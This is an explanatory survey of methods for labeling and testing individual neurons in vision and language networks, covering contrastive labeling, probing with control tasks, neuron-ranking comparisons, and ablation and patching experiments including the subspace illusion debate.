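In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) search the dataset for a contrasting image for each of a neuron's top 30 images. They choose the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, that activates the neuron less than average. If a neuron responds to cardboard boxes and many of its top images show cats in boxes, the contrasting images might show cats without boxes.

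They use the contrasts partly to generate candidate labels, by showing both sets of images to a vision-language model and asking what appears in the first set but not in the second. This raised the average number of distinct labels from 390 to 529, out of 600 labels for 200 sparse autoencoder features. For the model that gained most, the labels' correlation with the features' activations rose by over 18%.

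To choose among the candidates, they represent each image as a CLIP vector of length 1 and subtract what a top image x⁺ shares with its contrasting image x⁻:

v = x⁺ − γ (x⁺ · x⁻) x⁻

Setting γ to 1 removes everything in the direction of the contrasting image, and setting it to 0 removes nothing. The method averages the results, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and selects the label whose CLIP vector best matches the average. For one feature, nearly all the top images contained spiders, and other methods produced the label "spider" or "garden spider". The contrasting images contained spiders and insects but no webs, and the new method produced "spider web". Images generated from that label activated the feature strongly, while images generated from the spider labels did not.

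Bouanani and colleagues compared this method with three others on 200 units from each of four networks. Two of these, CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens, choose labels from the top images. The third, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), fits labels to the whole range of activations. The table gives averages over the four networks. All the methods started from candidates generated with contrasting images. "Activation on generated images" is a share of the unit's maximum activation on real images.

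| Method | Activation on generated images | Area under the ROC curve | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, γ = 1 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.257 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 43% | 0.88 | 0.251 |
| SemanticLens | 40% | 0.85 | 0.248 |
| Linear Explanations | 40% | 0.88 | 0.283 |

The contrastive method is best at finding labels for concepts that strongly activate the unit. Across the whole range of activations, its labels are only marginally better than CLIP-Dissect's and worse than those from Linear Explanations. This makes sense because the method still starts from the top 30 images and uses no information about what causes moderate activations.

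Subtracting too much can also make a label worse. One feature responded to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction removed what the animals had in common and produced the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ at 0.5, the label was "African elephant". In a test on medical images of skin, CLIP represented the top and contrasting images almost identically. With eight diagnoses as candidates, full subtraction gave a correlation of only 0.12, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens. With γ at 0.5 and candidates generated from contrasting images, the correlation rose to 0.25, the highest of any method.

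### Sampling across the whole range

The most direct remedy is to include moderate, weak and zero activations when choosing or testing a label. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* describes a scoring method from Anthropic that samples short excerpts across a wide range of activations. For a rarely active feature, this method tests whether the label can distinguish large activations from zero.

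Linear Explanations uses the whole range of activations to choose the label itself. Each label is a weighted sum of properties, such as three parts "dog" and two parts "cat". *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports an average correlation of 0.38 between predicted and actual activations in ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. Much of the gain comes from allowing several properties in one label. When *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) limited every method to a single property, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank to 0.24 against 0.19. The lead was larger in a vision transformer, at 0.30 against 0.19.

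The predictions for these scores came from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Having people judge every image in a dataset of 50,000 instead costs about $600 per label. A small random sample is cheaper but usually useless for a rare property. Neuron B's property has a base rate of 0.001, so 84% of random samples of 180 images would contain no example of it.

*Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses importance sampling, which favours the images that matter most to the result and then corrects for having favoured them. An image's contribution to the correlation depends on how far its activation and its property value are from their averages. The activation is known, and SigLIP estimates the property. The method draws images with a probability that is 80% based on this estimated contribution and 20% uniform, then weights each image by

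weight = probability under uniform sampling ÷ probability actually used

An image that is 50 times as likely as usual to be selected counts one-fiftieth as much. This correction distinguishes the method from simply mixing top examples with random ones. The method needs about one-thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

Human error is another problem. The raters, recruited online, were wrong about 23% of the time. If one image in 1,000 has a property, a single rater would mistakenly mark about 230 of the other 999. The study therefore combines several ratings using Bayes' rule. If an image has a 5% chance of having the property before anyone rates it, the chance rises to 66% when three raters all mark it. If two mark it and one doesn't, the chance is only 15%, although a majority vote would count the property as present. This approach cuts the number of ratings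 needed by about two-thirds.

Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of a large study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image networks, with labels from five methods, 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. Linear Explanations did best, with a correlation of only about 0.2. The comparison may have favored it, because SigLIP supplied both its labels and the starting probabilities for combining the ratings. Two recent methods that use language models to describe the top images did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to labels that were too specific. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL had the opposite fault of being too broad.

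## Probing accuracy

Probing starts with a property, unlike a search for a neuron's top examples, which starts with the neuron. A researcher labels inputs as having the property or not, trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict the labels from activations, and measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. The probe may receive activations from one neuron, a chosen few, or a whole layer, and the evidence that high accuracy gives about a single neuron depends on this choice.

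### Probes on one neuron

A linear probe on one neuron learns only a weight w and a bias b. It predicts that the property is present when w × f(x) + b is above zero, where f(x) is the neuron's activation on input x. Training the probe therefore amounts to choosing an activation threshold and which side of it counts as "present". If the probe does well on new inputs, the neuron's activation alone is enough to predict the property on inputs like those in the test dataset.

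Raw accuracy is a poor measure of this when the property is rare, because always answering "absent" is nearly always right. The example neurons show how little accuracy can mean:

| Accuracy | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "absent" | 0.950 | 0.999 |
| Answering "present" when the neuron is active | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Most accurate probe on the neuron | 0.960 | 0.999 |

Reading A directly beats the constant answer by one percentage point. Reading B directly does worse than the constant answer, even though B's activity makes its property eighteen times as likely. Because the property is usually absent even when B is active, a probe trained for accuracy on B would always answer "absent", scoring 0.999 but detecting no cases of the property.

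Researchers often avoid this problem by building a dataset in which half the inputs have the property. Always answering "absent" then scores only 0.5, but accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which is higher for B (0.93) than for A (0.79).

Some studies score single neurons without training a probe. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sorts sentences by a neuron's activation and computes average precision, an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies protein language models, uses the area under the ROC curve and subtracts it from 1 if most of the neuron's activations on the concept are negative. This rule detects neurons that the concept pushes strongly below zero, but it would miss a neuron that averages −1 on the concept and −3 elsewhere, even though a trained probe could easily distinguish the two cases.

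### Sparse probes

A sparse probe may use at most k neurons, and the researcher has to choose which. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia language models. A layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which form more than 134 million pairs, so testing every set becomes impossible as k grows. The fastest shortcut keeps the k neurons with the largest difference of means. A slower one trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and repeats until k remain. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an algorithm that proves its choice is the best possible among the neurons that pass an initial filter on difference of means.

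They scored the probes by F1 rather than accuracy, and used precision and recall to correct labels. One neuron found with a probe for passive verbs had high recall but low precision. It was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another, from a probe for verbs in general, had high precision but low recall, because it was active on most verbs but not on passive ones.

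A high score shows only that a neuron separates the property from the negative examples in the dataset. To find neurons for two-word phrases such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 passages ending in the phrase and 8,000 ending in a pair that matched it in only the first or only the second word. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they were also active on many unrelated phrases. Another neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score.

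When k is greater than one, the result applies to the set of neurons, not to each neuron in it. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many other things. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, but none of the three should be labeled a "social security" neuron on its own.

A probe can score low with one neuron and high with several for other reasons too. The property may be the union of several neurons, such as "athlete" from separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on, or the intersection of several, such as "living female footballer" from three neurons that each have a clear label. A neuron left out of the chosen set may still encode the property, because if two neurons carry the same signal, the sparsest probe needs only one of them.

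Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a neuron that responds to false statements. Probes with few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected unexpected words rather than falsehood.

### Weights in a whole-layer probe

A probe on a whole layer gives every neuron a weight, and many studies rank neurons by the size of these weights. But a large weight doesn't mean that a neuron is informative. Suppose neuron P's activation is the sum of the property (0 or 1) and some unrelated background quantity, such as the brightness of a picture. Neuron Q's activation is half the background. The four cases below are equally common:

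| Property | Background | Neuron P | Neuron Q | P − 2Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Q is 0 or 1 equally often whatever the property's value, so it carries no information about the property, and a probe on Q alone can do no better than guessing. A linear probe on P alone classifies at most three of the four cases correctly. But P − 2Q equals the property exactly, so a probe on both neurons gives P a weight of 1 and Q a weight of −2. Q's weight is larger in magnitude partly because Q has a smaller range. If the researcher rescales both neurons to the same spread, the weights become 1.12 for P and −1.00 for Q, and Q still looks almost as important as P.

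Statisticians call Q a suppressor variable. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model that predicts the disease has to adjust the reading for age, and therefore gives age a nonzero weight. Conversely, *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that an informative location in a brain scan can receive a weight of zero if the probe's training penalises large weights and other locations are enough for the prediction. The paper recommends interpreting a probe's accuracy and not its weights.

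Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2014, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes. The researcher multiplies the weights w by the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ:

corrected weights = Σw

This gives each neuron's covariance with the probe's output, which is 0.25 for P and 0 for Q. For one common probe, linear discriminant analysis, the weights are

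w = Σ⁻¹(μ_class − μ_rest)

so the correction simply returns the difference of means. The researcher could have computed that without a probe.

The original weights still describe how to read the property, but they do not reliably show where the network stores it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that removing the direction a probe reads leaves information that another linear probe can recover, but removing the corrected direction does not. In the example, the corrected direction is P itself, so removing it leaves only the uninformative Q.

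### Control tasks

A probe with many inputs can also reach high accuracy by memorising. For example, if the activations identify each word, a part-of-speech probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner, even if the network never represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that every occurrence of "dog" might count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, the probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. The control gap is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. (Hewitt and Liang call it "selectivity".)

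They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and over 20 points on the control task. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, though the control task shows only that the probe could have memorised the answers. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably widened the gap between the two accuracies, but dropout, a popular way to keep probes from overfitting, did not.

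The control gap can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than the first layer's, but a wider gap (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from making words easier to identify, not from representing parts of speech better. Researchers still use control tasks in much the same form, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

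A linear probe on one neuron has little capacity to memorise, because it can only divide words at a single threshold. The risk of memorisation grows with the number of neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained linear probes to recognise parts of speech from randomly chosen BERT neurons. Accuracy was 81% with 30 neurons and 92% with 100. With neurons chosen by the best of the four selection methods they compared, it was 95% and 98%. With 100 neurons, high accuracy is weak evidence that the researcher picked the right ones.

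### Simple and powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, for which any probe gives a lower bound:

I(activations; property) ≥ H(property) − the probe's average log loss

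The log loss, in bits, is the uncertainty that remains after the probe's prediction. A weak probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so it gives a looser lower bound on the information than a better probe would.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. In real language "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a lookup table is the ideal solution. Choosing probes by their control gap therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

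If BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences, its activations contain everything that the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their own argument, a perfect probe would then measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, and reveal nothing about BERT. They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed set of numbers regardless of context. Their probes recovered more information about parts of speech from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In English, the probes reduced uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but say that nobody has defined ease of extraction well.

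The right probe for a single neuron depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on French text and either 0 or 2 on everything else. A nonlinear probe can identify French perfectly, but a linear probe, which has only one threshold, can't separate 1 from both 0 and 2. Together, these results support the claim that the neuron carries information about French, but not the claim that it detects French by being active.

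The control gap can also depend on the activations as well as the probe, because activations that make words easy to identify make the random labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. It found a smaller gap for a probe based on prompting than for a linear probe, which had a gap of 40.8 points, or a nonlinear probe, which had a gap of 24.4, although its other experiments suggested that the prompting probe was the most selective of the three. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that combines final accuracy with the effort of learning the task, and reports that researchers who use it don't need to tune the probe with control tasks.

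### Antverg and Belinkov's three rankings

Many studies use one probe both to rank neurons and to test the ranking. They train the probe, keep its top k neurons, and treat its accuracy on those k as a measure of the ranking's quality. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses a good ranking with a good classifier. They compared three ways of ranking the 768 neurons in a layer of M-BERT:

- Linear trains a linear probe on the whole layer and ranks neurons by the average size of their weights.
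- Gaussian assumes that activations follow a bell curve for each value of the attribute. It adds neurons one at a time, always choosing the neuron that most improves its predictions.
- Probeless trains nothing. It ranks neurons by the difference between their mean activations for different values of the attribute, such as singular and plural.

They then gave each ranking to both the Linear and the Gaussian classifier. For comparison, they reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random one. They ran every pairing of ranking and classifier on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers.

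In almost half the combinations, all three rankings beat the random one, which beat all the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier, using random neurons or even a reversed ranking, was more accurate than the Linear classifier with its own top neurons. In other cases, the Linear classifier was more accurate even with random or reversed neurons. In those cases, the activations didn't follow a bell curve, and the Gaussian classifier sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common answer.

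The Gaussian classifier's success seems to come partly from memorisation. Beyond a certain number of neurons, its control gap was smaller than the Linear classifier's in every combination. Even with poor rankings, it outperformed the Linear classifier on most of the part-of-speech tasks, which include many function words, such as pronouns, that a probe can easily memorise.

A fair comparison of neuron rankings uses the same classifier for each. The Linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with the Linear ranking for small sets of neurons, but less accurate for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually gave lower accuracy than both. Each ranking generally gave higher accuracy than the same ranking reversed, whichever classifier was used, so all three find informative neurons.

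The order changed when Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top k neurons of each ranking and counted how often M-BERT then predicted the right word in the wrong form. For each neuron, the shift was

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the other form − mean for the current form)

with α falling from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. They increased k until the effect levelled off. These are some of the results for layer 12, with the number of neurons shifted in brackets:

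| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

Across eight attributes and three layers, Probeless had the largest effect in 19 of 24 cases and Linear in the other five. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses.

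The experiment favours Probeless, however, because it moves each neuron in proportion to its difference of means, which is what Probeless ranks by. The neurons Probeless selects therefore move the furthest. Since the differences aren't standardised, Probeless also favours neurons whose activations are large in general, like neuron D. When Antverg and Belinkov set neurons to zero instead, they saw no clear difference between the rankings. Probeless also caused more unrelated errors than the other rankings. Its lead was smaller in another multilingual model, XLM-R, where it had the largest effect in 11 cases and Linear in eight, with five ties. Gaussian's weak results are harder to attribute to the experiment's design. It came behind Linear in most cases in both models, and neither ranking is tied to the intervention in the way Probeless is.

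### Agreement between ranking methods

Since nobody knows which neurons are the right answer, Fan and colleagues compared ranking methods by how well they agree. Their premise is that a neuron found by several different methods is more likely to be informative. They tested six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R:

- Probeless and Gaussian, as in Antverg and Belinkov's study.
- Intersection over union, with a threshold on each neuron's activation.
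- Three linear probes that penalise large weights in different ways. Lasso pushes most weights to zero, ridge spreads weight across correlated neurons, and elastic net combines the two penalties.

For each method, they took the top 10, 30 or 50 neurons and computed the overlap (intersection over union) with every other method's selection. They also combined all the rankings into one by a vote that gives more weight to higher positions, and measured each method's overlap with the result. These are the averages for parts of speech in BERT:

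| Method | Overlap with other methods | Overlap with combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Intersection over union | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Every method agreed with the others more than chance would predict. But the paper's main finding, that the best methods share over 60% of their top neurons, applies to only a few pairs. Elastic net shared up to 66% with Probeless and 64% with lasso, while ridge shared at most 29% with any method. Agreement also depended on the layer. Elastic net's overlap with the combined vote fell from 0.544 in BERT's sixth layer to 0.391 in the last, where Fan and colleagues think neurons are more strongly correlated. Probeless's overlap fell only from 0.550 to 0.515.

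Fan and colleagues call Probeless the most reliable method, partly because it agrees with methods that work very differently, but the methods are less independent than they look. As a lasso penalty increases, the last neuron to keep a nonzero weight is the one with the largest difference of means, which Probeless also ranks first. Elastic net includes the same penalty. Three of the six voting methods are also variants of one linear probe, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can outvote a different one.

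Gaussian's low score could therefore mean either that it selects poor neurons or that it finds informative neurons the other methods miss. Antverg and Belinkov's probing results support the second possibility for small sets of neurons, since even the Linear classifier did better with Gaussian's neurons than with its own. The methods can also all make the same mistake, because none of them can separate properties that always occur together in the dataset, such as Hindi and its script.

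## Ablation and other interventions

To find out whether the rest of the network uses a neuron, researchers intervene by changing the neuron's activation while the network is running and measuring how the output changes. Activation statistics and probes can't show whether the neuron is used.

### Types of intervention

Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed or unrelated value, to remove the information it carries. Patching replaces it with the value from another input that the researcher has chosen, and amplification raises it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on singular nouns, which make up 60% of inputs, and 4 on plural nouns. On a plural noun, the interventions have these results:

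| Intervention | New activation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average over a dataset | 2.8 |
| Peak ablation | The most common value | 2 |
| Resampling | The value from a random input | 2 or 4 |
| Patching | The value from a chosen input | 2, from the same sentence in the singular |
| Amplification | A high value, such as five times the original | 20 |

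*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compares the first four methods and describes zero ablation as the most common. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a version that searches for the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

The neuron in the example never takes the values 0, 2.8 or 20, so these interventions send later parts of the network a signal they don't normally receive. Some of the damage may come from this strange signal rather than from the missing information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation more disruptive than mean ablation. With zero ablation, a reduced model needed more of its original components to perform well. The choice matters less when a neuron's mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*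 (2025) compared the damage from the two methods in seven language models. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models, whose mean activations were almost zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means were often further from zero.

Resampling and patching give each neuron a value it normally takes, but they can create combinations of values that never normally occur. For example, if two neurons are always both 2 or both 4, patching can set one to 2 while the other is 4. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. If the normal activations of two neurons fill a circle, patching one neuron can produce a point 1.41 times as far from the centre as the edge is. Patching is certain to stay within the normal region only if that region is a box with sides parallel to the neurons'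 axes.

An intervention that puts the network in an unusual state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes, A and B, in which the network answers "A" if any of three later units is active. Adding the difference between the class averages to a class-B input changes the answer to "A", but for one of the two class-B inputs, the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every real class-A input. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the experiment shows how the network normally recognises A. Antverg and Belinkov's experiments on M-BERT carry this risk, because some of their shifts were several times the difference between averages.

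*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, tries to detect such cases by measuring how far a patched activation lies from the normal average, scaled by the normal spread, and flagging distances above 2. That threshold is reasonable for one neuron but too low for a component with many. The average squared distance of normal activations equals the number of neurons, so with 768 neurons a typical distance is about 28, and the rule would flag nearly every activation.

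### Necessary, sufficient and specific effects

A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if setting its activation to the right value produces the behaviour, even on an input that normally would not. Its effect is specific if changing it leaves other behaviours intact. A neuron can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a neuron that keeps later activations at a workable scale may be necessary for everything the network does, and so not specific to any one behaviour.

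Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured necessity and specificity for sets of units in five language models. For each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, they estimated every unit's importance on 1,000 examples. They kept the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples, then set them to zero and computed

necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without selected units) ÷ normal accuracy

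specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own units − average drop from ablating other tasks' units

Li and Subramani ablated large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, and also single neurons. The large components were necessary for most tasks but not specific to them. Ablating the components selected for a task lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating those selected for another task, depending on how they estimated importance. For single neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. But the selected neurons made up only about 4% of the important neurons on a typical example, so they account for little of how the model handles any one input.

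The necessity formula needs the comparison with random units because ablating almost any units lowers performance somewhat. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selected the 1% of units most responsive to grammar and set their activations to their means. This lowered performance on grammatical tests by 7.88%, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%.

### Testing a label by ablation

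Even a large and specific drop in performance doesn't show which property a neuron encodes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed five of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Arithmetic performance fell by about 60% and general performance by 1%, while ablating five random heads had no clear effect on arithmetic. The selected heads matter for arithmetic, but they might encode digits, operators, the positions of numbers or something else.

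To test a label, a researcher needs to predict which inputs and which outputs the ablation will affect. Suppose two neurons both have the label "plural noun", and a language model has to continue sentences with a verb. This invented table shows how much ablation raises the error rate, in percentage points:

| Error in the verb | Subject | Neuron F | Neuron G | Matched random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
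| Number | Plural | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Number | Singular | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Tense | Plural | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Tense | Singular | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The first row supports both labels equally. The other rows support the label only for neuron F, whose ablation affects the number of the verb after plural subjects and little else. A single figure can summarise the comparison between inputs:

label effect = (rise with the property − rise without it) − the same difference for random neurons

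For errors of number, this difference is (12 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 11 points for F and 1 point for G. For errors of tense, it is zero for F, as expected from its label. The random neurons should come from the same layer as the selected neuron and have similar activation frequencies, activation sizes and outgoing weights. Otherwise, ablating the selected neuron might do more damage just because it is more active. This comparison doesn't require highly selective neurons to do the most damage overall.

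If a neuron is already silent on singular subjects, zeroing it there changes nothing. Zero ablation can then cause damage only on plural subjects, which makes that part of the test too easy to pass. The comparison between number and tense is more informative in this case. The researcher can also test sufficiency by giving the neuron its usual plural activation when the subject is singular. If the label is right, the model should choose the plural form of the same verb rather than make errors of every kind.

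### Redundancy and compensation

Ablation can also miss neurons that the network uses. Suppose plural and singular nouns are equally common, and two neurons each have an activation of 1 on plural nouns and 0 on singular nouns. The network chooses a plural verb if the two activations sum to more than 0.5.

| | Plural noun | Singular noun |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sum 2, plural verb | Sum 0, singular verb |
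| One neuron at zero | Sum 1, plural verb | Sum 0, singular verb |
| Both neurons at zero | Sum 0, **singular verb** | Sum 0, singular verb |
| Both neurons at their mean | Sum 1, plural verb | Sum 1, **plural verb** |

Zeroing either neuron alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. The type of ablation also affects which nouns the network gets wrong. Setting both neurons to zero causes errors on plural nouns, while setting both to their mean causes errors on singular nouns. If the network's threshold were 1.5 instead of 0.5, zeroing either neuron alone would cause errors on plural nouns, even though every activation would be the same as before.

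Compensation is harder to detect because the substitute is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a finding by McGrath and colleagues that language models contain backup components, which activate when an ablation disables another component. Suppose a backup neuron activates on plural nouns only when the main neuron is inactive. In normal use its activation is always zero, so it carries no information and no probe can find it. Ablating only the main neuron has no effect because the backup takes over. Ablating only the backup also has no effect because its activation was already zero.

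Researchers can detect compensation by separating the direct effect of an ablation from its total effect, as *Successor Heads* (2023) does. They measure the direct effect while holding later components at their normal activations, and the total effect while letting those components respond to the ablation. If the main neuron normally adds 1 to the score for a plural verb and the backup fully replaces that contribution, the direct effect of ablation is −1 and the total effect is zero.

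### A network with three neurons

Even in a very small network, a neuron can carry information about the input without affecting the output. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that multiplies a number x by the input weights (1, 0, 1) to get the activations of three neurons, then adds these up using the output weights (0, 2, 1). Its output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. The first neuron carries x but has an output weight of 0, the second is always 0 despite its output weight of 2, and only the third both carries x and contributes to the output.

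| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | x | 0 | x |
| Output weight | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Information about x | Complete | None | Complete |
| Output if it is zero | x | x | 0 |
| Output if it rises by 1 | x | x + 2 | x + 1 |

Neuron 1 would get a perfect score on any test of information or readability, but it has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is always silent, so ablating it does nothing, but amplifying it has the largest effect of the three. The output comes entirely from neuron 3.

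A researcher can also patch a direction, which means changing several neurons together in fixed proportions. Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in the value from the input 5, using the direction that neurons 1 and 2 share equally, (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2:

1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
2. Along the shared direction, these have the values 1 ÷ √2 and 5 ÷ √2, a difference of 4 ÷ √2.
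3. Adding this difference along the direction changes the activations by (2, 2, 0), from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is now 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch has fully replaced the old output with the new one, as patching neuron 3 would have done, although neuron 3 still has its old value. The difference between the inputs came from neuron 1, and the shared direction passed half of it to neuron 2, whose output weight doubled it. Patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone would have had no effect.

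### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe an interpretability illusion in which a direction (a one-dimensional subspace) seems to carry a property through the network. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the property but affects nothing, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gave something to. To continue correctly with "Mary", the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had found that attention heads handle this information and that the neurons in layer 8 contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in those neurons so that patching it between sentences with opposite name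 orders would make the wrong name more likely than the right one. They also trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. The table shows the average percentage of the right name's log-odds advantage over the wrong name that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the advantage on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
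|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in layer 8 had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream had neither problem. After replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't be evidence of something the layer learned. They expect such directions in most layers of neurons between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

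Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good explanations. They apply it to neuron 3 in the three-neuron network, which accounts for the entire output. The output depends only on the sum of the neurons' activations weighted by (0, 2, 1), and the part of neuron 3's direction that lies along this vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching with this part alone changes it only to 1.8. Neuron 3 therefore keeps only 20% of its effect and seems illusory.

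By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40%, so the test ranks the two the wrong way round. If the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, both neuron 3 and the misleading direction keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues are therefore mistaken that rescaling would make neuron 3 look worse still. The test can't separate the two in this network with or without rescaling, because the network has only one output and both directions shrink to the same combination. Makelov and colleagues had warned that the distinction is artificial here, since a different choice of coordinates would swap the directions' roles.

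The objection also matters for single neurons in real networks. GPT-2's layer 8 has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. On average, at least three-quarters of a neuron's direction, by squared length, lies in the disconnected part, so a large disconnected part doesn't by itself show that a neuron's label is wrong.

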